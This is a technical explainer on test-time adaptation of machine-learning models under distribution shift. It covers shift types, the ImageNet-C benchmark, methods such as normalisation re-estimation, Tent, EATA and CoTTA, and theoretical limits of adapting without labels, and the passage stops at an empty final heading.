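# Models that adapt after release: test-time adaptation, changing data and the difficulty of evaluating it

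## What goes wrong when data change after a model is released?

Test-time adaptation means changing a trained machine-learning model during use, based on the inputs it receives and usually without anyone supplying the right answers. Normally, developers train a model on one collection of data, freeze it and release it. This works as long as the data in use resemble the training data, but often they stop doing so. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) give the examples of X-ray images from an unfamiliar scanner, dirt building up on a factory camera, and a self-driving car in a sandstorm. The frozen model keeps processing inputs in the way that suited the old data, and its accuracy falls, sometimes slightly and sometimes to almost nothing.

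A model here is a function. It takes an input x (a photograph, an email, a list of symptoms) and returns a prediction of a label y (the animal in the photograph, spam or not spam, a diagnosis). What it returns depends on its parameters, or weights, which are simply stored numbers; the image classifier that appears most often in this literature has about 25 million of them. Training sets these numbers. A program compares the model's predictions with the known labels of some examples, expresses the total error as a single number, the loss L, and works out for each parameter how the loss would move if that parameter rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. The program then shifts every parameter a little way downhill:

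θ_new = θ_old − α∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, and the learning rate α sets the size of each update, called a gradient step. Computing the loss over a whole dataset is slow, so each step normally uses a batch, a group of perhaps 64 examples that the model processes together.

The same formula works after release. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the field's basic update in this form, with a loss that can be computed from unlabelled inputs. The source model is the trained model before any adaptation. A fixed model is one whose parameters do not change after release, and it is the baseline that every adaptive method has to beat.

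### Which part of the data moves

Statisticians describe data of this kind with a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting a given input together with a given label. It splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The joint distribution p(x, y) is the product of p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y|x), how likely each label is given the input. It is also the product of p(y), how common each label is overall, and p(x|y), how likely each input is within a given class. A distribution shift is any difference in p(x, y) between training and use, and the usual names for shifts depend on which of these terms changes.

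In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of labels given an input, p(y|x), does not. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. The pixels are quite different, but the correct label for a cartoon of a cat is still "cat".

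In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, a disease may become more common but still produce the same symptoms. Where the classes overlap, p(y|x) changes too, so the same cough is more likely to be caused by influenza in January than in July.

Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for the same input. For example, the name for a soft drink varies across the United States. A revision of the diagnostic criteria for mental illness can also change the correct diagnosis for the same patient.

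(A warning about vocabulary: engineers who work with data streams say "concept drift" for any change in p(x, y) at all. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, use it that way, and call a change in p(x) alone "virtual drift" and a change in p(y|x) "real drift".)

Real cases often mix the types. In card fraud, shoppers change their habits over the holidays while fraudsters change their tactics. Sometimes the model itself causes the shift. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants notice and all start wearing Oxfords, so shoes no longer predict repayment. Releasing the model has changed both p(x) and p(y|x).

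A system that adapts without labels can detect covariate shift from the inputs, but it can miss concept shift, because the right answers can change while the inputs look the same. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that detecting a change in p(y|x) typically takes labelled data. Unsurprisingly, the large majority of test-time adaptation methods address covariate shift, according to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024), a survey of more than 400 papers.

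### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Shifts also differ in pace. A sequence of data whose distribution changes over time is called a non-stationary stream. A sudden change is complete as soon as it begins. Khan and Sadaoui give the example of consumer behaviour at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In a gradual change, old and new conditions occur side by side for a time while the new ones slowly take over. A common example is machinery wearing out. Some researchers distinguish incremental change, which passes through intermediate states with no clear before and after, as when a climate slowly changes. In recurring change, earlier conditions return, as with holiday shopping every year.

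After a sudden change, a fixed model is wrong at once, while gradual change can degrade it so slowly that nobody notices for months. When changes recur, a model that never adapts does badly, like the textbook's recommendation system that keeps offering Santa hats long after Christmas, but a model that discards everything it learned about December has to relearn it eleven months later.

### ImageNet-C

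Much of the evidence about adaptation comes from a single test, ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They used software to corrupt the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in 15 ways, each at five severities. Three kinds of noise imitate low light, the random arrival of photons and bit errors. Four kinds of blur imitate poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera and a camera moving quickly towards its subject. Four corruptions imitate weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The rest are digital and consist of altered contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression. Because the object in each picture and its correct label stay the same, ImageNet-C tests only covariate shift.

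The model usually tested is ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier from 2015. Its accuracy on clean ImageNet images is 76.1%. Schneider and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 39.2% across all corruptions and severities. At severity 5 alone, Maharana and colleagues report 82.0% error, or about 18% accuracy. Accuracy at that severity also depends heavily on the type of corruption. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), it ranges from 58.9% for brightness to 1.8% for impulse noise on the same photographs.

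Papers often report a different number, the mean corruption error. For each corruption, one adds up a model's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The score is the mean of the 15 ratios, as a percentage. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, so it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. Its score is close to its clean accuracy of 76.1% only by coincidence.

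Fog or noise in an image does so much harm partly because of the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers, known as activations, that pass from one layer to the next. The common version, batch normalisation, subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its spread, so that the next layer receives values of a standard size centred on zero. During training, the layer computes the mean and spread from the current batch, but after release it uses stored values from the training set. Corrupted images produce activations with a different mean and spread, so the stored values no longer fit, and every later layer receives numbers in a range that training did not cover. Schneider and colleagues recovered part of the lost accuracy by replacing only these stored values.

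The 18% figure needs some care, though, because severity 5 is extreme and ResNet-50 is old. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object completely. Fixed models have also improved a great deal since ResNet-50. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter image encoder that reaches 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet with its weights frozen and a simple classifier trained on top. On the paper's measure for ImageNet-C, where lower is better, the encoder scores 19.6, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor.

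Newer models still lose accuracy when images are distorted, and it is hard to tell by eye which distortions will hurt them most. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested open vision-language models, which take pictures and text together, on multiple-choice questions with distorted images. On the more visual of its two question sets, severe darkening lowered the accuracy of nine such models by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while mild glass blur lowered it by 8.1. The worst distortions, which included enlarging the image by resampling and stretching it elastically, lowered accuracy by up to 34 points.

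### Four responses

Developers who expect their data to change can do something about it before release, between training and use, at intervals afterwards, or continuously.

Training a model in advance to be robust to new conditions is called domain generalisation. Developers gather labelled data from several settings, or distort their training images, and hope that the model will also work in settings they did not foresee. This requires no data from the new conditions and adds no computation at prediction time. It can work well. In the comparison by Schneider and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained with two strong kinds of artificial distortion averaged 58.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C without any adaptation, against 39.2% for the standard network. But the parameters are fixed after training, and Xiao and Snoek point out that performance degrades when the new data are very different from anything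 in training.

If developers know where a model will be used, they can collect inputs from that setting and adapt the model to them once. Domain adaptation trains on the labelled source data and the unlabelled new data together. A source-free variant starts from the finished model and makes repeated passes over the new data, which helps when privacy rules prevent access to the original training set. Both methods require collecting the inputs first and running an extra phase of training, and both produce another fixed model. A hospital that adapts a model to its scanner would have to adapt it again after replacing the scanner.

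Retraining is the standard remedy in industry. In Khan and Sadaoui's loop, a program predicts the label of each new example, compares the prediction with the true label, and tracks the error rate. When the rate passes a statistical threshold, the program retrains the model on a window of recent labelled examples and discards older ones. Other operators skip the detection and update continually. When the data change slowly, a few gradient steps from the existing weights are enough. Retraining requires correct labels that arrive soon, but a bank may learn only weeks later that a payment was fraudulent. According to Dive into Deep Learning, after a drastic concept shift one probably can't do much better than collecting new labels and training from scratch.

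Test-time adaptation needs less than other forms of adaptation, only the source model and the unlabelled inputs as they arrive. But in the strict form of the problem, each batch comes once, the prediction is due immediately, and there is time for only one gradient step. Maharana and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 60 miles per hour, which covers nearly 30 metres during a one-second delay. Without labels, the procedure itself also provides no way to check whether a step helped or did harm.

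| Response | Original training data | Data from the new conditions | When the work happens | Parameters in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training for robustness | Labelled, ideally varied | None | Before release | Fixed |
| Adapting once | Labelled; none in the source-free variant | A collected set, usually unlabelled | Between training and use | Fixed |
| Periodic retraining | Optional | Recent examples with labels | At intervals after release | Fixed between versions |
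| Test-time adaptation | None | Unlabelled inputs as they arrive | During use | Changing |

### Context, store and weights

So far "changing the model" has meant changing its parameters, but a system built around a model can also change elsewhere. Suppose a shop that uses a language model to answer customers shortens its refund period. An employee can put the new rule in the context, the text that the model receives with each question. The rule then applies only to that exchange unless the software inserts it again. The employee can instead edit an external store, a collection of documents or notes that the software searches before each answer. That edit lasts until someone deletes it, and anyone can read it. Engineers can also change the model's parameters by running gradient steps on text that contains the new rule.

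For models with billions of parameters, where full retraining during use costs too much, Maharana and colleagues see promise in similar options: changing only the input, consulting an external knowledge base, or training small added modules. A customer who rents a model over the internet and cannot access its parameters can use only the first two options. The model's parameters may then stay fixed while the system around it behaves differently every week.

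Changes to the weights, including the stored means and spreads of normalisation layers, are the hardest to inspect because no single number among millions corresponds to the refund rule. A gradient step on one foggy street scene also alters the computation for every later image, foggy or clear, until someone restores a saved copy of the source model.

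## How can a model correct itself without being told the right answers?

Correct labels aren't available during use, so every method of test-time adaptation replaces them with something software can compute from the inputs alone. This substitute may be the average activations in the network, an invented task whose answers are known automatically, the model's confidence in its own predictions, or the predictions of a second model. Each substitute is a reliable guide to the correct labels only under certain conditions, and the methods differ mostly in how they handle the cases where it isn't.

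### Re-estimating the normalisation statistics

The cheapest method has no loss and takes no gradient step. A batch-normalisation layer treats each of its features separately and computes

x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. A fixed model uses the μ and σ of the training set. The adapted version recomputes both from the current batch and does not change any learned parameter. If fog lowers a feature's mean from 5 to 3, the layer now subtracts 3 instead of 5, so the next layer still receives values centred where they were in training.

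Two groups published this idea in June 2020. Schneider and colleagues used it to raise ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. Because a small batch gives unreliable estimates, they also tried mixing the new statistics with the stored ones:

μ_mixed = N/(N + n) · μ_stored + n/(N + n) · μ_batch

They mixed the variances in the same way. The batch holds n images, and N sets how many images the stored value counts for. With N = 16 and a batch of eight, the new data get a third of the weight. With this mixing, even a single image was enough to lower the mean corruption error from 76.7 to 71.4. Without the stored values, it took about eight images to match the fixed model, but by 32 images the error had levelled off at 62.2.

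The other group's paper, *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020), tested whether the statistics have to come from the same images the model is classifying. The group computed them once, from the first batch of each corruption, and reused them for all the later batches, and the results were only marginally worse. So the layer needs an estimate of what the fog does to the features in general.

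Re-estimating the statistics only works if the images in a batch share the same shift. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, re-estimation barely reduced the error, from 61.1% to 60.9%. It also does harm when the stored statistics were already right. Nado and colleagues saw it lower accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3% on ImageNet-v2, a set of newer photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure. Re-estimation also seems to hurt networks trained on very broad data. Schneider and colleagues found that it raised the mean corruption error from 45.7 to 47.3 for a large network first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, perhaps because the stored values already covered blurred and noisy pictures.

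The network also has to contain batch normalisation. Vision transformers, which have replaced older designs in much of computer vision, use layer normalisation instead. Layer normalisation computes its statistics from each input separately, so there are no stored values to replace.

### A batch of nothing but cats

There is another condition, which is easier to miss. The batch has to contain roughly the mix of classes that the training set had.

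In an invented example, one feature in a normalisation layer has a value of around 8 for cats and around 2 for dogs, and the training set held equal numbers of each. The layer therefore stores a mean of 5 and a spread of about 3. After normalisation, a typical cat has a value of +1 and a typical dog −1, and the next layer has learned to treat positive values as evidence for a cat.

Now a batch of three clear cat pictures arrives, with values of 7, 8 and 9. With the stored statistics, they come out at 0.67, 1 and 1.33, which is correct. But the batch's own mean is 8 and its spread is 0.82, so with re-estimated statistics they come out at −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The first cat is now further on the dog side than a typical dog. The layer has subtracted the mean of 8, which was the evidence that these were cats. A larger batch would not help if it also held only cats.

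Such batches are common outside the laboratory. Maharana and colleagues point out that consecutive frames from a car's camera mostly show the same few kinds of object. They report that NOTE, a method from 2022, deals with this by computing the statistics separately for each image. A feature has values at many positions in an image, so one image is enough to give a mean and a spread, and the other images in the batch no longer matter. NOTE also keeps a memory of earlier images, and it can run on batches of one. Normalising each image separately probably loses some useful information, because an image's own average can also carry information about its class. When Nado and colleagues built networks that normalised every image using only its own statistics, the confidence estimates on corrupted images improved but accuracy got worse.

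LAME edits only the network's predictions and leaves the network itself unchanged, including its stored statistics. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* as a more conservative method, after finding that existing ones worked well only in narrow experimental set-ups. According to the survey *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023), LAME balances keeping the edited probabilities close to the original ones against giving similar probabilities to images that resemble each other. It makes small corrections repeatedly until another round changes almost nothing.

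Suppose a batch contains ten similar-looking cats, and the network gives nine of them a probability of 0.8 for "cat" but the tenth only 0.45. LAME moves the tenth prediction towards those of its neighbours, so that image is labelled "cat" too. A one-class batch, which ruins re-estimated statistics, therefore suits LAME because the neighbours share a label. LAME also carries nothing over to the next batch, so errors cannot build up. But it can only adjust the predictions the network already makes. If fog makes the network mistake all ten cats for jellyfish, LAME will label them jellyfish too. It also helps less in a shuffled batch drawn from 1,000 classes, where few images have a neighbour of their own class.

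### An invented task with free answers

Improving the features themselves means changing the weights, which requires a loss. Test-time training gets this loss from an auxiliary task for which software can generate both the questions and the answers. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a task in which a program rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network predicts the angle. No human has to label the image because the program records the angle it used.

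Their network is shaped like a Y. The lower layers are shared, and above them one branch classifies the object while the other predicts the rotation. Before release, the developers train the whole network on both tasks at once by adding the two losses. During use, the standard version handles each image as follows:

1. The program makes randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the image and rotates them.
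2. It takes ten gradient steps on the rotation loss, which changes the shared layers.
3. The classification branch, which has not changed, predicts the object from the altered features.
4. The program discards the changes and restores the original weights.

This is episodic adaptation, in which the model returns to its starting state after each input, batch or type of shift. Sun and colleagues also tried an online version, which keeps the changes from one image to the next and takes only one step per image.

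It isn't obvious that practice at judging rotations should help a network to recognise a cat. Let l_m be the loss on the main task and l_s the loss on the rotation task. After one small step of size η on the rotation loss, the main loss is approximately

l_m(θ − η∇l_s) ≈ l_m(θ) − η⟨∇l_m, ∇l_s⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The step on rotations then also lowers the loss on objects, whereas a negative inner product means the step raises it. Sun and colleagues proved a version of this for smooth, convex losses. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the researchers also measured the inner product on 75 corrupted test sets and compared it with the improvement from test-time training. The correlation was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online one. This strongly supports the explanation,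 but an operator cannot use the inner product as a safety check because computing ∇l_m requires the missing label.

The tests used CIFAR-10-C, which applies the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. At the highest severity, an ordinary fixed network misclassified 34.6% of the images on average. A fixed network with joint training on rotations, the fairer baseline, misclassified 33.3%. Adapting to each image separately reduced the error to 31.0%, and the online version reduced it to 20.4%. A single image evidently contains little information about the shift, and most of the gain came from accumulating changes over thousands of images with the same corruption.

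On a set of video frames, test-time training with the rotation task raised accuracy from 66.7% to 77.8% for ships and from 15.5% to 21.6% for dogs, but left it at 70.2% for aeroplanes. Sun and colleagues found that most of the aeroplane pictures had black margins on two sides, which reveal the rotation regardless of the object. And when an aeroplane is against a plain sky, even a person often cannot tell which way is up. A task that is too easy or impossible produces no useful gradients. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) replaced rotation with a richer task, in which the network fills in hidden parts of the image.

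Test-time training is slow, since a prediction with ten gradient steps takes at least 20 times as long. The more serious restriction is that the developer has to plan for it before release, because it does not work on a finished classifier that lacks the second branch.

### Making the model more confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, removed that restriction with a loss that needs only the model's ordinary output. A classifier assigns a probability p_c to each class c, and the entropy of the prediction is

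H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Entropy is zero when a model gives one class all the probability and highest when it gives every class the same probability. Wang and colleagues found that, on corrupted images, lower-entropy predictions were more often right and heavier corruption raised the entropy. They therefore proposed entropy minimisation, which updates a model to make its predictions more confident.

For each batch, Tent first re-estimates the normalisation statistics, as in the method above, and makes its predictions. It then computes the average entropy of these predictions and takes one gradient step to reduce it, updating only γ and β, the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. The new values take effect from the next batch. When Wang and colleagues updated all the weights instead, the result was never better than the source model.

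With only two classes, it is possible to see exactly what an entropy step does. The network produces a single number z, called a logit, and the probability of the first class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to p is ln((1 − p)/p), which equals −z, and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

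For a prediction with p = 0.6, z = 0.405 and the gradient is −0.405 × 0.24, or about −0.097. A step downhill with a learning rate of 1 raises z to 0.503 and p to about 0.62. This calculation doesn't use the true label, so the step is the same whichever class is correct. The ordinary training loss, −ln of the probability given to the right class, falls from 0.51 to 0.47 if the first class is correct and rises from 0.92 to 0.98 if the second is. Repeating the step only moves p further from one half.

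Sharpening predictions can help because all the images in a batch pass through the same γ and β, so a step that sharpens one prediction also changes the others. If most of the predictions are right, the shared change tends to move the doubtful ones towards the right answer. An experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this account, because the network adjusted to the corruption and not to particular images. They adapted it on one set of corrupted images and tested it on another. With sets of equal size, the error differed by less than 0.1 points from that of a network adapted on the test images themselves.

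On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for re-estimated statistics alone and 50.2% for a network trained in advance on specially designed noise. When a model trained on photographs of house numbers was tested on handwritten digits, one pass of Tent over the new data cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0%. In the opposite direction, from handwriting to house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. This fits the two-class calculation, because when seven predictions in ten are wrong, extra confidence mostly goes to wrong answers. On CIFAR-10.1, a new test set collected in the same way as the original, Tent brought no improvement, although the fixed model loses accuracy there.

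### Filters and anchors

The two-class formula also shows a weakness in Tent, which lets a doubtful image influence the shared parameters nearly as much as a clear one. The gradients at p = 0.6 and p = 0.95 have similar sizes, 0.10 and 0.14. But if the model's probabilities are accurate, predictions with p = 0.6 are wrong four times in ten, and those with p = 0.95 are wrong one time in twenty.

*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* found that adapting on high-entropy images can hurt performance, as Xiao and Snoek report, so its method, EATA, computes the entropy of each prediction and updates only on images below a set threshold. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), the aim is to avoid overfitting to unreliable or redundant images. This also saves computation, since the skipped images need no gradient.

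A filter cannot catch confident mistakes, however, so EATA also ties the weights to their original values. It adds a penalty to the loss:

λ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i,source)²

The sum runs over the parameters being updated. F_i, the Fisher information, uses squared gradients to estimate how strongly the model's predictions depend on parameter i, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Changing a parameter therefore incurs a larger penalty the more the model's old abilities depend on it. Maharana and colleagues note that EATA computes F_i on source data, so someone has to run that calculation while those data are still available.

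SAR, from 2023, guards against single large gradients that throw the model off course. Its objective has two parts, one inside the other:

min over θ of [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ r of H(x; θ + Δ) ]

The inner part searches for the change Δ, within a distance r of the current weights θ, that raises the entropy most. The outer part then adjusts θ to lower that maximum entropy. The model ends up in a flat region of the loss, where a small error in the weights changes the predictions very little, so one bad update does less damage. SAR can run on networks that use other kinds of normalisation than batch normalisation.

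The most direct anchor is to average the current weights with those of the source model. ROID, which *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* describes, does this continually, so part of the source model always remains. All of these anchors depend on the source model being worth staying close to, which is doubtful when it starts out wrong 71% of the time, as in the house-number test.

### A slower copy as the teacher

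A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction, used as if it were the correct answer. The model usually trains on it with the ordinary training loss, using the most probable class in place of the true label. For doubtful predictions, this gives a larger gradient than entropy minimisation. For the two-class prediction with p = 0.6, the gradient is −(1 − p) = −0.4, four times as large as the entropy gradient, and one step with a learning rate of 1 takes p to 0.69, compared with 0.62 for entropy minimisation. Above about p = 0.78, the entropy gradient is larger. At p = 0.95 it is 0.14 in size, against 0.05 for the pseudo-label gradient. Because the pseudo-label gradient is largest for predictions barely above one half, pseudo-label methods usually discard labels below some level of confidence.

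CoTTA, the 2022 method that started most of the work on continual test-time adaptation (adaptation over a long, changing stream, with changes carried forward), takes its labels from a steadier source. It runs two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, which both start as the source model. Maharana and colleagues describe the steps for each batch:

1. The teacher predicts class probabilities. If the source model's confidence in an image is low, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several distorted versions of that image.
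2. The student takes a gradient step that brings its own predictions closer to the teacher's.
3. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's: θ_teacher ← 0.999 θ_teacher + 0.001 θ_student.
4. A random selection of weights goes back to the source values.

The factor of 0.999 makes the teacher change so slowly that an occasional bad batch hardly affects it. The usual CIFAR-10-C test has 150,000 images in batches of 200, or 750 updates. Since 0.999 to the power of 750 is about 0.47, the source model still makes up almost half of the teacher at the end of the test. Unlike EATA's penalty, the random restoration in the last step ignores how important each weight is. If the chance of restoration were 1% per batch, a weight would return to its source value once every hundred batches on average, whatever the student had learned in the meantime.

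Averaging over time and over distorted copies reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If a severe shift makes the teacher classify every truck as a car, it will probably classify all the distorted copies as cars too, and the student will learn the same mistake. CoTTA also roughly doubles the memory needed and requires several extra passes for each uncertain image.

### What each method gains

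Maharana and colleagues compiled results for these methods from the original papers and earlier comparisons. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified at the highest severity, averaged over the 15 corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, the corruptions come one after another and the model is not reset between them.

| Method | What changes during use | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on ImageNet-C |
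|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed source model | Nothing | 43.5 | 82.0 |
| Re-estimated statistics | Means and spreads | 20.4 | 65.2 |
| Tent | Means and spreads, scales and shifts | 20.7 | 62.5 |
| SAR | Weights, towards flat regions | 20.3 | 57.2 |
| NOTE | Statistics of each image | 20.2 | 60.5 |
| EATA | As Tent, with a filter and an anchor | 17.8 | 58.8 |
| CoTTA | All weights, with a teacher | 16.2 | 56.2 |
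| RMT | Weights, with a teacher and stored images | 13.9 | 54.8 |
| Continual-MAE (different network) | Weights, by filling in hidden patches | 12.6 | not listed |

The simplest method reduces error the most. On CIFAR-10-C, re-estimating the stored means and spreads removes 23.1 percentage points of error without a loss function or gradients. CoTTA's second network, repeated predictions and random restoration remove another 4.2. Many papers report a dramatic improvement over the fixed source model, but most of it may come from re-estimation, which nearly all methods for these networks include. The more elaborate methods contribute more on ImageNet-C, where re-estimation removes 16.8 points and CoTTA a further 9.0, although the adapted model still gets more than half of the images wrong.

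Continual-MAE hides the image patches the network is least certain about and trains the network to reconstruct their edge patterns. It has the lowest error, 12.6%, but this is not comparable with the other results because it runs on a vision transformer. The comparison does not give that transformer's error without adaptation, so it does not show how much the method reduced the error. RMT has the lowest error on the common network. It combines a teacher with a memory of earlier images and a loss that is less sensitive to wrong pseudo-labels.

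Tent includes re-estimated statistics and adds gradient steps, yet its error is 0.3 points higher than that of re-estimation alone. In the original paper its error was 3 points lower on the same kind of test, at 14.3% against 17.3%, but there the network could update on the test images before predicting. The figures for single corruptions suggest that Tent's updates become harmful as they accumulate. On Gaussian noise, the first corruption in the sequence, Tent's error is 24.8% and that of re-estimation is 28.1%. By the twelfth, reduced contrast, Tent's error is 20.3% and that of re-estimation is 12.6%. Re-estimation starts afresh with every batch, whereas Tent reaches the contrast images with scales and shifts already adjusted to eleven other corruptions. Over longer streams, such accumulation can ruin a model completely.

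Differences of a point or two between methods mean little, since the figures come from different papers. The test also uses large, well-shuffled batches, which suit methods that re-estimate statistics but are not the conditions NOTE was designed for.

### Outside teachers and forward passes

Entropy minimisation, pseudo-labels and CoTTA's teacher all derive the correction from the same model that needs correcting. Some recent work uses a second, independent model. In CoDiRe (Maharana and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is a frozen copy of CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. CLIP converts images and texts into lists of numbers, placing matching pairs close together, and classifies a picture by finding the nearest of several phrases, such as "a photo of a cat". The adapting classifier learns to match CLIP's predictions. CLIP does not change, so it cannot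 drift along with the classifier, and because the two models are independent, they are less likely to make the same errors. But the operator has to run a second large model during use. If CLIP is more accurate on the new images, it might be better to use CLIP directly, unless the smaller classifier can later work without it.

CLIP itself can also need adapting. BATCLIP (2025) updates both the part of CLIP that processes images and the part that processes text.

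Other methods avoid gradients. Computing a gradient requires storing every layer's activations and running backward through the network, which is often too much for a phone or camera. FOA (2024) adds a few adjustable vectors, called prompts, to the input of a frozen network and searches for better ones using only forward passes. TDA (2024), designed for models like CLIP, stores confident predictions in one cache and unreliable ones in another, and uses both to adjust the output for each new image.

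FOA and TDA still need access to a network's internal features. A customer who receives only the output probabilities can refine them, roughly as LAME does, or alter the images before sending them. Maharana and colleagues conclude that no existing method achieves both strong adaptation and practical efficiency when only the output probabilities are available.

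## What can unlabelled data reveal, and how fast should a model follow them?

Without labels, a test-time adaptation method can use only the source model and the inputs. If two situations supply the same inputs in the same order, the method makes the same updates and predictions in both, even when the correct answers differ. Suppose adaptation raises accuracy on a two-class task from 70% to 80%. If the inputs stayed the same but every correct label were reversed, the same updates would lower accuracy from 30% to 20%.

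The argument holds even if the only labels in doubt are those of inputs on which the source model and the adapted model disagree. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, construct two worlds with exactly the same distribution of inputs, in which the two models disagree on 70% of them. On these inputs, the adapted model is usually right in world A and the source model is usually right in world B.

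| | Error of the fixed model | Error of the adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 56.25% | 25.00% |
| World B | 21.00% | 52.75% |

If the two worlds are equally likely, any rule for deciding from the inputs whether to adapt will be wrong at least half the time on average. A wrong decision loses at least 31 percentage points here, so the rule loses at least 15 points on average compared with always choosing correctly. Collecting more inputs doesn't help, since even an unlimited supply would look the same in both worlds. To do better, the operator needs an assumption that rules out one of the worlds.

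### Why covariate shift is not enough

The natural assumption is covariate shift, under which the same input always keeps the same label. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that this assumption guarantees very little for a learner that receives labelled examples from the source and unlabelled examples from the new conditions. A model that is trained and then adapted without labels is such a learner, so the limits apply to test-time adaptation too.

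One of their examples uses closely spaced points on a line. The training data contain only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the new data contain only the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. Covariate shift holds because no point has two labels, and the two sets of inputs can be arbitrarily close together. Yet a simple cut-off that is perfect on the training data gets nearly all the new data wrong. Photographs pose a similar problem. A new photograph almost never matches a training photograph pixel for pixel, so assuming that identical inputs have the same label doesn't help to label it.

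Earlier work had found two conditions that together do allow a guarantee. For any classifier h in the family under consideration,

|error on new data − error on source data| ≤ λ + d

Here d measures how much the distributions of the two sets of inputs differ, counting only differences that matter to classifiers in the family. λ is the smallest sum of source and new error that any single classifier in the family achieves. Ben-David and colleagues proved that neither a small d nor a small λ alone guarantees a low error in the new conditions, even under covariate shift. If only one of them is small, then for every learner and every sample size, some labelling gives an error of at least one half with a probability of at least one half. Developers can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but they need labels from the new conditions to measure λ.

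They also showed how a sensible-looking correction can go wrong. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, where the label is 0. The classifier can only choose a cut-off, answering 1 below it and 0 above it. The best cut-off is 0.7, which misclassifies only the inputs above 0.9. Then suppose all the new inputs fall between 0.9 and 1. A common remedy gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs, which here moves the cut-off to 1. For the same unlabelled inputs, this reduces the error from 100% to zero if the new labels are 1, as in training, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0.

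These are worst cases, and real data are rarely this difficult. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes settings where unlabelled data from the new conditions provably help, and where most of the required examples can be unlabelled. But even under the paper's very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

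### Equal entropy, unequal accuracy

Even when the images and their correct labels are fixed, the loss may not identify a good model, because many different settings of the weights can reach the same low entropy. Researchers call this underspecification. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran DeYO, an entropy-based method, five times on ImageNet-C photographs with severe zoom blur, one image at a time, changing only the random seed. The final entropies all fell between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy reached only 34.6%.

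Five runs on one corruption are too few to estimate the usual spread, but they show that an operator who picked the run with the lowest entropy would have picked badly. Shamsi and colleagues instead adapt several copies of the normalisation parameters, make them diverge during adaptation and combine the resulting predictions, which improved accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points in their tests. This avoids relying entirely on one run that may be poor, although it cannot identify the best one.

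Software can also create ambiguity by discarding information, such as the order in which images arrive. Jhawar and Wang presented the same images from CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class relative of CIFAR-10-C, in either shuffled or correlated order. The best of five options, including leaving the model fixed, differed between the two orders in 157 of 270 pairs. A program that summarises the whole set and ignores order cannot tell the two apart. On another dataset, the researchers could pick the best option in 93.3% of cases using 11 statistics about how the fixed model's outputs changed over time, compared with 45.6% using summaries without order. The advantage of using order disappeared when they generated streams at random instead of in matched pairs.

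### What label shift makes possible

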